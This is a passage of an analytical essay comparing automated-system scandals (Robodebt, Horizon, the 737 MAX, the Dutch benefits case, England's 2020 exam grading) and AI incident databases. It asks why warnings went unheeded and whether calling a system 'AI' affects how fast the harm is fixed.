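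The national ombudsman called for compensation for those families in August 2017. The country's highest administrative court softened its interpretation of the law in October 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The authorities have since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. Alongside compensation, the government set up a public register of algorithms and gave the data protection authority a role in coordinating their supervision. The reforms used the label "algorithm", although most people learned of the model only after the worst harm had happened.

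### What AI incident databases include

Several organisations collect cases of harm from AI, and their rules for what to include affect what researchers can learn. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts reports of harm or near harm in which an AI system seems to have played a part. Its loose definition of AI covers machines doing things people usually associate with human intelligence. The database has entries for the 737 MAX crashes, Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and the 2010 flash crash. Horizon doesn't appear to have an entry, which is consistent with the definition because few people associate adding up sales with intelligence.

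The entries for MCAS and Robodebt show that the editors care more about whether automation does harm than about which technique it uses. A second collection, AIAAIC, is similarly broad, and its full name refers to "AI, algorithmic and automation" incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor instead uses software to search news articles for incidents involving AI, so it is likely to miss a case that reporters describe as a computer error.

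All these collections depend heavily on the press, which makes them a poor source for the missing study of news coverage. They are unlikely to include an accident that no reporter covered, so the average number of stories per incident would be too high for every kind of machine. The incident count also rises when reporters become more interested in AI, even if harm stays the same.

### Why the warnings went unheeded

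The table measures each delay from a warning that people in authority could hardly have missed. The count could start earlier. For example, the third delay would be more than three years if counted from the Boeing engineer's question.

| Case | Technique | Warning | First effective action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Hand-written averaging | Legal advice, late 2014 | Averaging alone abandoned, November 2019 | 5 years |
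| Horizon | Ordinary accounting software | Seven cases in the press, May 2009 | High Court ruling, December 2019 | Over 10 years |
| 737 MAX | Hand-written control software | First crash, October 2018 | Aircraft grounded, March 2019 | 4½ months |
| Dutch benefits | Learned model and a strict repayment rule | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | Court softened the rule, October 2019 | Over 2 years |

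The lack of an AI label is a poor explanation for these delays. Australians were calling the scheme "robo-debt" by January 2017, and it drew heavy press coverage and a Senate inquiry that year, but it continued for almost three more years. The name helped attract public attention but did little to stop the debts. Authorities acted fastest in the 737 MAX case, where nobody talked about AI.

Deference to computers describes Horizon very well, because the courts presumed the program was right. It describes Robodebt partly, since people had to disprove a figure a program had produced. Dutch officials and judges deferred more to a harsh reading of the law than to a machine. The 737 MAX pilots fought the software without knowing what it was.

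Many of the victims had little power. Welfare claimants and Dutch parents from immigrant families had little money for lawyers, and the Post Office could ruin a sub-postmaster before she learned that others had the same problem. Air passengers aren't especially poor, but a crash is public, kills many people at once and brings in independent investigators from several countries. That probably explains the short delay better than the passengers' status does.

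Oversight was weak in all four cases. The Post Office investigated its own accusations, the Australian government avoided appeals that might have produced a binding ruling, and the US regulator had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees. In the Netherlands, the courts upheld the harsh rule for years. But people look for weak oversight after every disaster and usually find some, so finding it in these cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

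A more specific explanation is that the operator often gained from the error, or at least didn't lose money from it. False debts looked like savings to the Australian and Dutch governments, and Horizon's false shortfalls brought the Post Office money. Knight Capital reacted within minutes to its faulty trading router because it was losing millions. A bank whose program wrongly paid customers too much would probably find the fault sooner than one whose program charged them too much, whatever the banks called their programs.

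All these comparisons suffer from selection bias. The cases are famous because the harm was great and lasted a long time, so long delays among them are no surprise. Three were also chosen because they lacked an AI label, so they can't show how often a label helps. Suppose there are 100 faulty systems that people call AI and 100 that they don't, and that 5 of the first group and 40 of the second turn into long scandals. The label would then matter a great deal. But someone who saw only the 45 scandals couldn't rule out that the label has no effect and that there are eight times as many faulty systems without it.

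In August 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school exams, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades. The model lowered nearly 40 percent of the grades that teachers had proposed for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. Students protested against "the algorithm", and the government dropped the model's grades after four days. The word may have given protesters a convenient target, but hundreds of thousands of families also got the results on the same morning, could compare them with the teachers' grades, and had university places at stake within weeks, while each sub-postmaster had faced a shortfall alone.

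To separate these causes, researchers would need a list of systems that weren't chosen for being well known, such as every automated system that a national audit office examined over ten years. For each system, they could record what it was called before anyone found a fault, who lost money from the fault, and whether the victims could find one another. They could then measure how long the operator took to fix the fault.
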